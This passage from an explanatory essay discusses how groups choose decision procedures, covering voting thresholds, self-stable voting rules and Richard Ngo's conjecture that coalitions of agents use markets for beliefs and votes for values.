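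How well property rights work after a surprise depends on how the parties defined them. If Bob owns a third of the machine's output, he automatically gets a third of the extra hours. If he owns the nights and an invention makes night work ten times as valuable, he gets a windfall nobody intended. If nobody owns some new resource, it goes to whoever has residual control, or the parties have to bargain again.

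### Bargaining over the procedure

Ngo suggests that parties could choose a procedure using the same bargaining solutions they would otherwise apply to outcomes. The table applies this to Alice and Bob's original machine, where all hours are alike and Bob's utility is the square root of his hours. It shows the product of their expected utilities when they consider only a ten-hour yield, and when they think yields of ten and forty hours are equally likely.

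| Procedure | Bob's hours out of 10 | Bob's hours out of 40 | Product, ten hours only | Product, both yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 3.33 | 3.33 | 12.2 | 39.6 |
| Bob owns a third | 3.33 | 13.33 | 12.2 | 45.6 |
| Cut-and-choose | 5 | 20 | 11.2 | 41.9 |
| Random ballot | 0 or 10 | 0 or 40 | 7.9 | 29.6 |

If Alice and Bob think only about ten hours, fixed weights and divided property tie for first place. The two procedures give Bob very different amounts after the update, but the parties' calculation leaves this out. Parties who consider only familiar cases can't distinguish between procedures that differ only in unfamiliar ones.

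This limits Ngo's proposal but doesn't defeat it. Alice and Bob can see that a third of the hours would adjust to a larger yield, while fixed weights would not, without imagining a software update. They only need to ask how each procedure behaves when quantities or tastes change, or when new options appear. That is easier than listing every situation, though they may still overlook a kind of change that matters.

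The table also shows that choosing a procedure is partly a fight over outcomes. Bob would get half the hours under cut-and-choose and only a third under the property rule, so he has a reason to call cut-and-choose fair. If the parties can't predict whom a procedure will favour, they have less reason to fight over it.

### Choosing a voting threshold before interests are known

Economists have studied how members of a group decide how many votes a measure will need before they know which measures will help or hurt them. In *Incomplete Social Contracts*, Aghion and Bolton (2003) argue that such a group will generally prefer some form of majority voting to unanimity if compensating the losers is wasteful. A high threshold protects minorities but means paying for their consent.

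Suppose a club has ten members and two kinds of measure may come up. A reform gains six members $300 each and costs the other four $200 each. A grab gains six members $100 each and costs the other four $300 each. The members who gain can compensate others for their votes, but taxes and paperwork raise the cost of each dollar of compensation to $1.50. Nobody knows in advance which side they will be on, so everyone wants the voting threshold with the highest average gain.

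| Votes needed | Average gain from a reform | Average gain from a grab | Overall average if 80% of measures are reforms | Overall average if 60% are reforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $100 | −$60 | $68 | $36 |
| 7 | $90 | −$75 | $57 | $24 |
| 8 | $80 | $0 | $64 | $48 |
| 10 | $60 | $0 | $48 | $36 |

With a threshold of eight, the six members behind a grab would have to spend $900 on two more votes to gain $600, so they give up. With a threshold of seven, they need only one more vote, which costs $450, so the grab still passes. Seven is worse than six because compensating the extra member also wastes money. The members should choose a simple majority if more than three-quarters of measures will be reforms, and a threshold of eight otherwise. If compensation wasted nothing, no threshold would do better than unanimity, because every reform would still pass and no grab would.

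Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi (2002), in *Endogenous Political Institutions*, extend this approach to leaders. A leader is good with probability *p* and proposes a reform, or bad and tries to seize part of everyone's wealth. The citizens choose the share *M* of the population that it takes to block a leader, so a measure needs the support of the remaining 1 − *M*. For a simple case in which people's gains from reform are spread evenly over a range, the best choice is

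*M* = ½ − 2*Ab*(1 − *p*)/(*p* × *l*² × *γ*)

Here *b* is the share of wealth that a bad leader would seize, *γ* represents the value of reform, *l* is the width of the range, and *A* represents uncertainty about how well the reform will turn out for everyone. If *b* is 0.4, *A* is 0.5, and *γ* and *l* are both 1, a measure should need 50% support when every leader is good, 60% if one leader in five is bad, and 70% if one in three is.

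In this model the citizens can't write a constitution that adjusts *M* to later events, because they can't describe those events in advance. But they know how likely a bad leader is and how much one would take. Like Maskin and Tirole's contracts, the model therefore covers situations that people can't describe but whose payoffs they can forecast. If a club faced something truly unforeseen, its members would have to guess how often a majority would abuse its power, but this is only one number, and past experience may help them estimate it.

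The members must also choose before they know their own positions. Aghion and colleagues point out that if the people who write a constitution know who will hold office under it, the rule that suits them may be bad for society.

### Voting rules that would vote themselves out

A group that has agreed on a procedure may later want to change it. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) study which voting rules would survive if members could use the current rule to replace it. In their model, a group will vote on a change, which passes if it gets at least a set number of votes, called the quota. The voters don't yet know which side they will take, but each has a known probability of favouring the change. Each voter gets 1 if the vote goes their way and 0 if it doesn't. A quota is self-stable if no other quota has enough supporters to replace it under the current one.

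In one example, four of ten voters are conservatives with a 1% chance of favouring change, and six are reformers with a 99% chance. The reformers prefer a quota of four. If exactly three people favour change, they are almost certainly all reformers, so each reformer has slightly less than an even chance of being one of them. If four people favour change, the chance is nearly two in three, so each reformer wants change to pass with four supporters but not with three. By similar reasoning, the conservatives prefer a quota of eight.

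A simple majority of six doesn't last in this group, because the six reformers have exactly enough votes to lower the quota to four. If they do, the four conservatives have enough votes to raise it to eight, and the reformers are then two votes short of lowering it again. Only quotas of seven and eight are self-stable.

In other groups, no quota lasts. Suppose three of five voters have a 50% chance of favouring change, the fourth has a 37.5% chance and the fifth has an 18.75% chance. If the quota is three, the first three would vote to lower it to two, and the last two would then have enough votes to raise it back to three, and would do so. Quotas of one, four and five don't last either.

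These conflicts arise because the voters differ. If they all have the same probability of favouring change, they all prefer simple majority rule, even if that probability is only 1%. This is because each voter is more likely to be on the larger side, whatever the final count.

A group can protect its voting rule by making amendments harder to pass than ordinary decisions. Barbera and Jackson prove that a simple majority for ordinary decisions, together with unanimity for amendments, is always self-stable. In their model, a simple majority produces the highest total utility because it always satisfies the larger side. Any other quota that helps some voters must therefore hurt at least one, who will block it. Requiring two-thirds support for amendments isn't always enough. In a group of five conservatives and eleven reformers, with the same probabilities as before, all eleven reformers want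 a quota below a simple majority, and they make up more than two-thirds of the group.

California had the opposite arrangement, where the rule was harder to satisfy than to change. Until 2000, local school bond measures needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority of the state's voters could change that requirement. They lowered it to 55% that year through Proposition 39, which passed with 53.4% and so would have failed under either threshold.

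Requiring unanimity to change a rule keeps it in place even if it turns out to be a mistake. If a surprise made the club's voting rule harmful to nine of its ten members, the tenth could refuse to change it or demand large concessions in return. The model has no such surprises, since the voters know everyone's probabilities and all have the same amount at stake, so it can show that a procedure will last but not that the group should want it to.

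### Markets for beliefs and votes for values

Ngo conjectures that agents who bargain over procedures would often end up using a market to settle what they believe and a vote to settle what they value. He calls this the coalitional agency hypothesis. If it is right, we could speak of a coalition's beliefs and goals even if it doesn't maximise a utility function, because the market's prices would be its beliefs and the result of the vote would be its goals.

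Ngo also reaches the same design by starting from active inference, a theory of the brain. In this theory, an agent makes predictions at many levels, and its goals are predictions so rigid that it acts to make them come true. When parts of the agent disagree, it averages their predictions, giving more weight to the more confident parts. Ngo points out that a part could then gain influence by overstating its confidence, and he looks for procedures that would remove this incentive.

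For beliefs, he suggests a prediction market. Suppose a share costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the rains come early. A trader who thinks early rain is 70% likely expects to gain 10 cents on each share she buys, and to lose money if she trades against her belief. For actions, he suggests an auction in which the parts bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect its reward. A part that bids more than it expects to earn will lose on average, though one reader objected that it might overbid to mislead its rivals and profit later. For values, he suggests a vote, preferably a random ballot, because no later event can show whose values were correct.

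Proofs support some of the pieces. Critch's theorem shows that an efficient agreement between parties with different beliefs shifts influence towards whoever predicts better, much as a market shifts money. Ngo takes this as evidence that bargaining over procedures leads to prediction markets. But the theorem describes the best policy for parties whose beliefs are already known. It doesn't show that they would report those beliefs honestly, or that they would choose a market over some other way of achieving the same shift. The support for votes on values is weaker still. Gibbard's 1977 result supports a random ballot if honesty is essential, but the parties might accept some dishonesty to avoid missing good compromises.

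Joining the pieces also creates a new problem, because procedures that are each incentive-compatible on their own may stop being so when one depends on the result of another. Suppose a coalition will go ahead with a plan only if the market gives it at least a 50% chance of success. One member thinks the chance is 30% but would gain $1,000 from the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. That member can buy 500 shares at 50 cents each to hold the price up, at an expected loss of only $100. Other traders could profit by selling to it until the price fell, but only if they noticed in time and had enough money.

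One critic suggested that a coalition might instead draw lots for a leader and so end up with a single utility function. Ngo replied that a randomly chosen leader is very far from the Pareto frontier. That is true in Lloyd's example, where the draw gives both theories about 0 instead of 9, but not in the ten cakes example, where a toss for all of them is efficient. Whether a coalition has reason to avoid a single leader therefore depends on how much its members can gain from compromise and whether they can trust the draw.

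Ngo describes his work on the hypothesis as vague and tentative, and nobody has yet stated it precisely enough to prove. A proof would have to specify which procedures the parties can choose from, what they know when they choose, and which bargaining solution they use, and then show that they end up with markets and votes. Ngo hopes that one theory will cover minds, companies and countries, but another critic doubts that it will cover evolved organisms. The parts of one animal live or die together, so they have much less reason to deceive each other than separate animals do. Safeguards against lying may therefore matter far more for a coalition of separate agents than for the parts of a single mind.
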